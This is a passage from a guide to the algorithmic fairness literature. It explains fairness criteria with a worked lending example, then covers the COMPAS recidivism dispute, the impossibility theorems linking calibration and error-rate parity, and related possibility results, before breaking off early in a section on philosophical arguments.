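# A guide to the literature on trade-offs between fairness criteria, accuracy and welfare in algorithmic decisions

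## The criteria, the vocabulary and the dispute that started the field

Banks use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, courts to help set bail, and health systems to help choose patients for extra care. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies when such decisions treat people fairly, especially when comparing groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Its researchers come from computer science, statistics, economics, law and philosophy. They have proposed many numerical tests of fairness and found that the tests conflict, so a bank that passes one will often fail another. Passing a test can also cost the bank money, and it does not always help the people the bank meant it to help.

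### Scores, decisions and errors

These systems usually work in two steps. An algorithm gives each person a *score*, typically an estimated probability of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying or the police arresting a defendant again. A *decision rule* then turns the score into a decision, often with a cut-off. A bank might lend only to applicants with a score above 0.5, for example. The outcome is observed later or not at all, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome.

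A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. It knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and uses that as the score.

| Group | Applicants at 0.8 | Applicants at 0.4 | Expected repayers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 16 + 32 = 48 | 0.48 |

The lender gains 1 for each repaid loan and loses 1 for each default. A loan to an applicant at 0.8 therefore earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a loan to one at 0.4 loses 0.2. A lender that cares only about profit approves the 70 applicants at 0.8, refuses the other 130, and expects to earn 70 × 0.6 = 42.

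A *confusion matrix* sorts such decisions into four cells. Approved applicants who repay are true positives (TP), and approved applicants who default are false positives (FP). Refused applicants who would have repaid are false negatives (FN), and refused applicants who would have defaulted are true negatives (TN). Under the profit-maximizing rule the expected counts are these:

| Group | TP | FP | FN | TN |
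|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 32 | 48 |

Most of the common fairness metrics are ratios of these cells, and the denominator determines which people each ratio describes. Some ratios describe people with the same true outcome. The true positive rate, TP/(TP+FN), is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, and the false negative rate is the share who don't. The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. Other ratios describe people who received the same decision. The positive predictive value, TP/(TP+FP), is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the negative predictive value, TN/(TN+FN), is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

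Even good reference works confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with everyone predicted to have the trait in the denominator, which gives FP/(FP+TP), the false discovery rate in statistics. In group A the false positive rate is 10/40, or 0.25, while the false discovery rate is 10/50, or 0.20. The word "positive" can also confuse readers because its meaning depends on the setting. In lending a positive decision favors the applicant, so a false positive hurts the lender, but in criminal justice "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive hurts the defendant.

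*Decision-maker utility* measures how well decisions serve the institution that makes them. Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is a special case that applies when both kinds of error hurt the institution equally. They do for this lender, so its most profitable rule is also its most accurate, with 134 right decisions expected out of 200. If a default cost the lender 5 instead of 1, even a loan with a 0.8 chance of repayment would lose money on average (0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2). The lender would then do best to lend to nobody, although the old rule would still be the most accurate.

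### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A *fairness criterion* is a condition that a score or decision rule must meet, and a *fairness metric* measures how far the score or rule is from meeting it. Most group criteria belong to one of three families. In this guide, G is the group, S is the score, D is the decision (1 for approval) and Y is the outcome (1 for repayment). Many papers instead use A for the group and R for the score. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

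*Independence* requires that scores or decisions have the same distribution in each group: S ⊥ G, or for decisions

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Independence, also commonly called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates when applied to decisions. The lender fails it because its selection rates are 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. Independence doesn't depend on outcomes, so an auditor can check it where outcome data are missing or untrustworthy. For the same reason, a lender could pass by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it selected the same share of each.

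*Separation* requires the same thing among people who share a true outcome: S ⊥ G | Y, or for decisions

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In other words, the groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, a condition also known as equalized odds. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. The lender meets neither criterion. A would-be repayer in A has a 40/60 chance of a loan, about 0.67, and a would-be repayer in B has a 16/48 chance, about 0.33. The false positive rates are 0.25 for A and 0.08 for B. Yet the lender treated any two applicants with the same score alike. The gap arises because two thirds of B's would-be repayers have a score of 0.4, compared with one third of A's, and the lender cannot tell repayers from defaulters at that score.

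*Sufficiency* turns the condition around. The same score must imply the same chance of the outcome in each group: Y ⊥ G | S, or

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s.

*Calibration within groups* also requires this common chance to equal s, so that 80 percent of people with a score of 0.8 repay in every group. For decisions, sufficiency requires the positive and negative predictive values to each be equal across groups, while *predictive parity* requires this only of the positive predictive value. The lender passes every version. Its positive predictive value is 0.8 in both groups (40/50 and 16/20), and its negative predictive value is 0.6 in both (30/50 and 48/80).

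The lender's score needed no special adjustment to be calibrated. A score equal to the true probability of repayment, given what the lender knows, is calibrated in every group that the lender's information identifies, and a model trained on plenty of data will often come close. A very crude score can also be calibrated. Suppose the lender scored all applicants at their group's repayment rate, 0.60 in A and 0.48 in B. Those scores would be calibrated within each group, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the lender would approve everyone in A and no one in B.

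A score can meet any one of the three criteria on its own. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the simplest examples. A constant score meets independence, and a score that predicts every outcome perfectly meets separation and sufficiency. Difficulties arise when a score is useful but imperfect.

An option is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the lender approved only the 50 strong applicants in A, it would earn 30 and its selection rates would differ by 0.50. Under the profit-maximizing rule, it earns 42 and the gap is 0.30. That is better on both counts, so approving only those 50 applicants is not on the frontier. A *welfare function* is a formula that combines the well-being of everyone affected, including applicants, into one overall value. The simplest way to combine several objectives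 is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each by a weight and adds the results.

### The testing debates of the 1960s and 1970s

All three criteria originated outside machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by bodies that receive federal money, and the tests that universities and firms used to select people immediately came under scrutiny. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the research that followed. In this research, a test score corresponds to a model's score, and later grades or job performance are the outcome.

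T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased for a subgroup if a single regression line predicting the outcome from the test score is consistently too high or too low for members of that subgroup. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of bias. In 1966, Robert Guion proposed that people with equal chances of success on the job should have equal chances of being hired, an early version of what computer scientists now call individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment.

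Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness lies in how an institution uses a test, and that groups can share a regression line even when selection is very unequal. He proposed that the number selected divided by the number who would succeed, (TP+FP)/(TP+FN), be equal across groups. The invented lender fails this criterion, with a ratio of 50/60 = 0.83 in A and 20/48 = 0.42 in B. Thorndike was willing to use different thresholds for different groups to equalize the ratio. He also saw that his definition and one based on individual predictions "will always be in conflict".

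The clearest statement of that conflict came from Richard Darlington in the same year. He restated the rival definitions in terms of correlations. Let r(G,Y) be the correlation between group and outcome, r(S,Y) the correlation between score and outcome, and r(G,S) the correlation between group and score. Each definition then fixes the value that r(G,S) must have for the test to count as fair:

1. r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y), which is Cleary's definition
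2. r(G,S) = r(G,Y), which is Thorndike's
3. r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y)
4. r(G,S) = 0

If group and outcome have a correlation r(G,Y) of 0.2, and test score and outcome have a correlation r(S,Y) of 0.5, the "fair" correlation between group and score is 0.4 under definition 1 (Cleary's), 0.2 under definition 2 (Thorndike's), 0.1 under definition 3 and 0 under definition 4. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Cleary's definition can't be met if the test predicts too poorly. With r(S,Y) = 0.1, for example, it would require an impossible correlation of 2. When the variables are normally distributed, Hutchinson and Mitchell match definition 1 to sufficiency, 3 to separation and 4 to independence. Thorndike's definition is midway between 1 and 3, and Darlington warned that such a compromise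 "may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern counterpart to it.

The criteria in use today soon followed. Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, proposed a model based on equal opportunity for potentially successful applicants, which amounts to equal true positive rates. Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values in 1973 without recommending them. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out full separation and full sufficiency for decisions, and rejected both. They argued that parity conditions could legitimize the discrimination they were meant to correct, and that institutions should instead maximize expected utility, placing some value on reducing disadvantage. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that part of this case was mistaken, because Petersen and Novick thought that equal error rates required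 equal base rates.

Research on quantitative definitions of fairness then nearly stopped. In 2001, Cole wrote that three decades of work had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair. Practice developed separately from this research. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking candidates by percentile within their own ethnic group, a method nicknamed "race-norming". Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

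### The COMPAS dispute

The subject returned to public attention in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). The article investigated COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe (now Equivant) that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The score draws on a questionnaire and does not use race. According to the article, it nonetheless wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

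ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters built their own dataset. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They found matching errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted scores of 5 and above, the medium and high bands, as "higher risk". They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although a new arrest is not the same as a new crime.

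| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.59 |
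| Negative predictive value | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The error rates are far apart, so COMPAS fails separation by a wide margin. Northpointe answered with a critique that focused on the predictive values instead. As ProPublica reported in its reply that July, the company argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for black and white defendants. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores, and said the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. The reason for that last claim is that a judge sees a score without yet knowing the outcome, so the judge can use the share of higher-risk defendants who go on to reoffend. That share is close for the two groups, though not equal.

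Northpointe also objected that combining medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only high scores made the disparity starker, since black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. The rates were 16 and 5 percent. The ratio had grown, but the gap had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 11.

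ProPublica also ran a regression in which black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and later rearrest. This is evidence of a disparity that those factors do not explain. It does not show that the scores meant different things in the two groups, because COMPAS also used questionnaire answers that the regression left out.

Parts of ProPublica's defense were wrong. In its technical response, ProPublica notes that a higher-risk rating raised the odds of rearrest by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and only 1.61 for black defendants, and infers that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the opposite. Among defendants rated higher risk, 59 percent of white defendants and 63 percent of black defendants were rearrested, because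 black defendants started from a higher base rate. In its July reply, ProPublica also wrongly describes 45 percent of black higher-risk defendants as misclassified, against 23 percent of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates, the share of defendants who were not rearrested who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, the disparity is reversed, since 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants were not rearrested.

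None of this overturns the original finding about how people who did not reoffend were scored. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and still be biased from the defendant's. ProPublica had tested for separation, while Northpointe had defended a form of sufficiency. Computer scientists soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ.

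## Theorems on which fairness criteria cannot hold together

Two proofs that the fairness criteria in the COMPAS dispute conflict appeared within a year of the dispute. One is about yes-or-no decisions and the other is about scores, and readers often confuse them. Both rely on simple arithmetic. A group's base rate determines how its error rates relate to its predictive values, so two groups with different base rates cannot match on all of them.

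### Equal error rates and equal predictive values

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the metrics for decisions in one equation. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains pn would-be repayers, and the lender approves a share TPR of them, so TP = pn × TPR. It also contains (1 − p)n would-be defaulters, so FP = (1 − p)n × FPR. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is FP/TP, which is the same as (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together and solving for FPR gives

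FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the invented lender with a cut-off of 0.5, the numbers are these:

| Group | p/(1 − p) | PPV | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.500 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.923 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.077 |

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds, p/(1 − p). The lender could equalize PPV and TPR by approving only 25 of the 50 strong applicants in A, picked at random. The TPR in A would fall to 20/60, the same as in B, and the PPV would stay at 0.80 in both groups. But the FPR would be 5/40 = 0.125 in A and 0.077 in B, a ratio of 1.625, which is also the ratio of the two odds. So predictive parity and equal opportunity can hold together, but requiring equal false positive rates as well creates a conflict. With the COMPAS base rates of 51 and 39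 percent, the same calculation gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

Error rates and PPVs can both be equal across groups with different base rates if PPV equals 1, because the FPR is then zero whatever the base rate. A lender achieves this if it approves only applicants who are certain to repay and reaches the same share of would-be repayers in each group. It need not predict perfectly, since it can still turn away many people who would have repaid. But if the negative predictive values must match as well, such imperfect prediction is ruled out, because the group with the higher base rate would have a larger share of repayers among its refused applicants.

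Chouldechova also showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 0.2, people who would not have reoffended serve 0.2 years longer on average in the group with the higher rate.

Her equation applies to predictive parity, which calibration does not guarantee, so calibrated scores in general need a separate theorem. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender satisfies predictive parity because every applicant it approves has the same score. If it lowered the cut-off to 0.3, it would approve everyone, and the PPVs would equal the two groups' base rates, 0.60 and 0.48, even though the scores would be as well calibrated as before.

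### Calibration and balanced scores

That theorem comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions on a score:

1. Calibration within groups, which the invented lender's score already meets.
2. Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
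3. Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone scores 0 or 1 and all the averages match. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but doesn't help the lender distinguish between applicants.

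The proof takes a few lines. In a group of n people with base rate p, let x be the average score of those without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. Calibration means that the scores of the people at any level s add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Summed over all levels, the scores in the group therefore add up to pn. The same total is also (1 − p)n × x + pn × y. Setting the two equal and dividing by pn gives

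y = 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × x.

Any calibrated score puts a group on this line. Every group's line passes through x = 0, y = 1, and its slope depends only on the group's base rate. The two balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at x = 0, y = 1. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so at that point the score predicts perfectly, giving 0 to everyone without the outcome and 1 to everyone with it.

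In the loan example, would-be defaulters in A have an average score of 0.500 and would-be repayers 0.667, which fits A's line, y = 1 − 0.667x. In B, the averages are 0.431 and 0.533, which fit B's line, y = 1 − 1.083x. Members of A score higher on average whether or not they would repay.

The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Matsui Smola and Smola give an explicit bound. If a score is calibrated in both groups, and the average score within each outcome class differs between the groups by at most d, then the average distance between score and outcome in each group is at most d divided by the gap in base rates.

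The bound is tighter when the base rates are further apart relative to the unfairness one is willing to accept. The lender's base rates differ by 0.12. If it required class averages within 0.01 of each other, its average error could be at most 0.083, far below the actual 0.40 in A and 0.45 in B. If it tolerated differences of 0.06, the bound would be 0.5, which rules nothing out because no calibrated score has a larger average error.

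Second-hand accounts sometimes mistakenly list demographic parity among the three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly distinguish their balance conditions from it, and write that in risk assessment it is "often neither feasible nor desirable". Its conflict with calibration is also much simpler than the conflict among the three conditions. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so if the base rates differ, the average scores must differ. Kleinberg and colleagues add that demographic parity is inconsistent with the two balance conditions when base rates differ, but they overlook an exception. A lender that gives everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies demographic parity and both balance conditions.

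### The three pairwise conflicts

The same reasoning extends to independence, separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ, any two of them leave very little room:

| Criteria required together | Scores that qualify |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect predictors |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

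Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan had proved versions of all three conflicts in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Their version of the conflict between separation and sufficiency assumed that the predictor is imperfect, and Matsui Smola and Smola showed that perfect predictors are the only exception.

For independence and separation, consider decisions. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under separation both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their selection rates differ by

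(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR).

Independence requires the difference in selection rates between groups to be zero. If separation also holds and the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, which means the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. The same argument applies to scores, with the whole distribution of scores in place of the selection rate.

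The product also gives the size of the conflict. TPR − FPR is at most 1, so if this lender had equal error rates, its selection rates could differ by at most 0.12, compared with 0.30 now. A lender that cares about both criteria may find a gap of 0.12 or less acceptable.

If a score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, each value s can be replaced with the actual chance of repayment at that value, which is the same in both groups. The new score is calibrated in each group, and it still satisfies separation because it depends only on the old score. By the theorem on calibration and balance, it must then be perfect. For independence and sufficiency, the same replacement produces scores that average 0.60 in A and 0.48 in B, but independence requires equal averages, so no score can satisfy both criteria, not even a perfect predictor.

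### How large the violations must be

These theorems prove that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation for a weighted total of the violations. The equation assumes that the score is *globally calibrated*, meaning that among all people with score s, counting both groups together, a share s have the outcome. The score may still be miscalibrated within each group.

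Let G equal 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Two totals measure the violations:

- miscalibration, M = E[Cov(Y, G | S)]
- imbalance, I = E[Cov(S, G | Y)]

M and I are both weighted sums of gaps between the two groups. Among people with a given score, the covariance of Y and G is the difference between the groups' outcome rates, multiplied by the variance of G at that score. M therefore adds up the calibration gaps, with the most weight on scores that are common and that both groups receive. Similarly, I adds up the gaps between the groups' average scores among repayers and among defaulters.

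The derivation repeatedly applies the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of U and V according to a third variable W:

Cov(U, V) = E[Cov(U, V | W)] + Cov(E[U | W], E[V | W]).

1. Split Cov(Y, G) by the score. Global calibration means E[Y | S] = S, so Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(S, G).
2. Split Cov(S, G) by the outcome: Cov(S, G) = I + Cov(E[S | Y], E[G | Y]).
3. Split Cov(Y, G) by the outcome, which gives Cov(Y, E[G | Y]). Substituting this and step 2 into step 1 leaves M + I = Cov(Y − E[S | Y], E[G | Y]).
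4. When Y is 0 or 1, the covariance of two functions of Y is Var(Y) times the change in each function as Y goes from 0 to 1. E[G | Y] changes by P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0). Y − E[S | Y] changes by 1 − Var(S)/Var(Y), again because of global calibration. Var(Y) − Var(S) is the score's mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between score and outcome.

The result is

M + I = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

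Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. In the loan example the squared error averages 0.16 for the 70 applicants at 0.8 and 0.24 for the 130 at 0.4, so the MSE is 0.212. Group A supplies 60 of the 108 repayers and 40 of the 92 defaulters, shares that differ by 0.1208. The budget is 0.212 × 0.1208 = 0.0256. The score is calibrated in both groups, so M is zero and the whole budget goes to imbalance:

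| Outcome | Average score in A | Average score in B | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.0178 |
| Would default | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.0078 |

The theorem on calibration and balance follows. If there are no gaps, the left-hand side is zero, so either the MSE is zero or A's share of all repayers equals its share of all defaulters, which happens only when base rates are equal.

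The equation also applies if the lender tries to remove the imbalance by giving all 200 applicants a score of 0.54, the overall repayment rate. Repayers in A and B would then have the same average score, and so would defaulters in A and B. But the MSE would rise to 0.248 and the budget to 0.0300. The whole budget would be miscalibration, because 60 percent of A and 48 percent of B repay at that one score. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score has a smaller budget to distribute.

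That conclusion depends on global calibration. If the lender gave everyone a score of 0.9, the weighted gaps would still total 0.0300, but the right-hand side would be 0.0457, so the equation would fail. A lender can usually restore global calibration by replacing each score with the repayment rate it has observed among people with that score. The scores may become miscalibrated again if later applicants differ from earlier ones.

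The conclusion also concerns a net total, in which gaps of opposite sign cancel. Suppose two equally large groups both have a base rate of 0.5 and everyone starts with a score of 0.5, so there are no gaps. The lender then finds data that predict repayment perfectly in the first group and are useless in the second. Repayers now score 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, which leaves the second group's repayers much worse placed, while defaulters score 0 and 0.5. The MSE has halved, and the budget is zero before and after because the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin note that gaps are not ethically acceptable just because they offset each other, and a regulator worried about the largest gap would need to measure it separately.

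The constraint is weaker still when outcomes can take more than two values. The equation in step 3 still holds, but its right-hand side can be zero for an imperfect score. An example from Elzayn and Goldin can be adapted to lending. Let the outcome be the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether a borrower will repay more than half, and assigns a score of 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Suppose that group membership is related to repayment only through this fact, with one group making up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half. The groups then have very different average repayments, but the score is calibrated in both, and people who repay the same share get the same score regardless of group.

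The impossibility returns if the group's share of borrowers rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes faster than the outcome itself. The example breaks the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point.

### Criteria that can still be combined

One way to keep calibration is to give up one of the balance conditions. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) defined a group's generalized false positive rate as the average score of members without the outcome, and its generalized false negative rate as 1 minus the average score of members with the outcome. Calibration fixes the ratio of the two rates in each group, so they rise and fall together. A designer can equalize either rate across groups, or one weighted sum of the two. Equalizing two different weighted sums requires perfect prediction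 if the base rates differ.

Their method makes the score worse for the group with the lower error. For a randomly chosen fraction of that group, it replaces the individual scores with the group's base rate. The score remains calibrated because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate. The group's error is highest when everyone in it receives the base rate, so the method works only if the other group's error is no higher than that.

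The loan example fails this test for both kinds of error. The generalized false positive rate is 0.50 in A and 0.43 in B, and giving everyone in B a score of 0.48 would raise B's rate only to 0.48. The generalized false negative rate is 0.47 in B and 0.33 in A, and giving everyone in A a score of 0.60 would raise A's rate only to 0.40. The lender can, however, equalize the sum of the two rates, which is 0.83 in A and 0.90 in B. Discarding its information on about 38 of A's 100 applicants would raise A's sum to 0.90.

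Pleiss and colleagues found their method hard to recommend because it helps nobody in the group with the higher error and leaves individual treatment to chance. They also proved that no other method satisfies the same constraints with lower error, given the best calibrated scores available. Another odd effect in lending is that the 38 applicants would all have a score of 0.60, above the cut-off of 0.5, so about half of them would get loans they would otherwise have been refused.

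A more promising approach is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates for the decision. Nothing proved so far rules this out, because balance compares average scores, while error rates depend only on which side of the cut-off each person falls. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a 2022 blog post, gives a small example. One group has 40 people with the outcome and 10 without it, and the other has 10 with and 40 without. A rule selects everyone who has the outcome and a fifth of those who don't, so both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Of the people selected, 40 out of 42 have the outcome in the first group and 10 out of 18 in the second. If those selected get scores of 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, and everyone else gets 0, the scores are calibrated within each group and a common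 cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the decisions. Separation still fails for the scores, since people with the outcome average 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score and a common cut-off c if and only if, in each group, the positive predictive value (PPV) is at least c and the negative predictive value (NPV) is above 1 − c. The "only if" half holds because approved people all have calibrated scores of at least c, so at least a share c of them must repay, while refused people all have scores below c, so less than a share c of them would repay. The "if" half holds because a score that gives every approved person their group's PPV and every refused person 1 minus their group's NPV is calibrated and yields the same decisions at cut-off c. The remaining task is to find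 decisions that meet these conditions and also have equal error rates.

At its present cut-off of 0.5, the lender cannot find any. It can if defaults become more expensive. Suppose a default costs 1.5 instead of 1, which moves the profitable cut-off to 0.6. A designer can then arrange the scores so that the lender approves 4 in 7 of the strong applicants in A, and in B all of the strong applicants and 1 in 14 of the weak ones. Both groups have a TPR of 0.38 and an FPR of 0.14. The calibrated scores that produce these decisions are as follows:

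| Group | Score of approved applicants | Score of refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.52 is the average for a pool that mixes A's weak applicants with the strong ones the lender turns away. The scheme breaks down at a cut-off of 0.5 because the lender would then want to approve the whole pool. By similar arithmetic, useful rules of this kind exist for cut-offs above 0.52 and up to 0.71. The predictive values of approvals are unequal, 0.80 and 0.71, as Chouldechova's equation requires. The scheme works by hiding information from the lender, which could earn more if it could distinguish between A's strong and weak applicants. Reich and Vijaykumar show that better data widen the range of possible solutions.

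All these results take the base rates as given. In Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), the base rates depend on the decision rule. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax law, at some personal cost. An algorithm then receives a noisy signal of compliance and makes a favorable or unfavorable decision. If a favorable decision is worth r to someone, they comply when their cost is at most r × (TPR − FPR). A group's base rate of compliance is the share of its members whose costs are that low.

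An institution can first equalize the error rates by adding noise to the decisions, then adjust r in each group until the base rates match. Equal base rates and error rates make the predictive values equal too. This is consistent with the older theorems, which make an exception for equal base rates.

However, the same decision may have to carry different consequences in the two groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Equal compliance requires r × (TPR − FPR) to be one unit higher in the second group. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, a favorable decision must be worth two units more there, perhaps through larger benefits or heavier fines. Equal stakes are impossible whenever costs are higher in one group across the whole distribution, which is how economists often represent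 structural disadvantage. Equal stakes can work without discouraging compliance if the same share of each group has costs below some level that is zero or higher. The model does not apply where the outcome is already fixed, as with a diagnosis or a past conviction.

### The Pokémon theorem and its premise

Matsui Smola and Smola's Pokémon theorem (2026) states that for any algorithm that passes every test on a finite list, there is always another test it fails. This differs from the classical results, which identify criteria that conflict with one another. The theorem is named after the Pokémon slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

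Each test compares two groups' averages of some function of people's data, such as their income or whether the algorithm would approve them, and the algorithm passes if the averages are equal. The theorem shows that if the groups' data have different distributions, an algorithm that passes every test on a list must fail some test that is not on it. The proof represents each group's data and each test as vectors in a space with infinitely many dimensions, chosen so that the dot product of a test and a group is the group's average. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors, which is not zero because the distributions differ. The algorithm passes a test when the test's vector is at right angles to δ. But δ also defines a test, which the algorithm fails because the dot product of δ with itself is positive. That test cannot be on the list, since every test on the list is at right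 angles to δ. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that the largest difference a list of tests can miss shrinks as the list grows, if one chooses the tests that capture the most variation in the data. When the data can take infinitely many values, no finite list reduces that difference to zero.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion that no checklist can certify fairness also requires the premise that any difference between the groups' data is potential unfairness. Suppose the lender drew lots. Selection rates and error rates would be equal across the groups, but their data would still differ, since half of A and a fifth of B are strong applicants. By the theorem, the lottery would therefore still fail some test, even though that test would describe the applicants and have nothing to do with how the lender treats them. A difference in shoe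 sizes would also be enough to produce a failed test. In an appendix, Matsui Smola and Smola largely concede this, writing that "whether the difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application".

Identical features would not guarantee a fair algorithm either. Two groups could look exactly alike in the lender's files and still repay at different rates, perhaps because the files leave something out. A score based on those files would then be miscalibrated for at least one group. Matsui Smola and Smola handle tests that involve outcomes by applying the theorem separately to the joint distribution of features and outcomes. This extends the theorem to more tests without changing the premise.

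A short list of tests is enough for a narrower idea of fairness. For yes-or-no decisions, one comparison of selection rates is enough to check independence, and two comparisons, of true and false positive rates, are enough to check separation. A score that can take any value between 0 and 1 needs a comparison at every cut-off, and the theorem shows that no finite number of tests is enough in that case. Matsui Smola and Smola also point out that d tests can certify any family of criteria built by adding up d basic quantities. A regulator that can name the quantities that matter for a loan can therefore check them all, even if the applicants differ in other ways.

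## Philosophical arguments over which criteria fairness requires

The theorems prove that certain statistical conditions conflict. Requirements of fairness conflict only if fairness requires each of these conditions, and philosophers disagree about which ones it requires. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) objects that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both capture something important, and argues that equal false positive rates do not. If Long is right, a lender with calibrated scores does not sacrifice fairness by having unequal false positive rates.

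### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) tests eleven criteria by describing an invented algorithm that is plainly fair and checking which of them it violates. If a fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require it. Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group membership, which he distinguishes from unfairness to a group as a whole.

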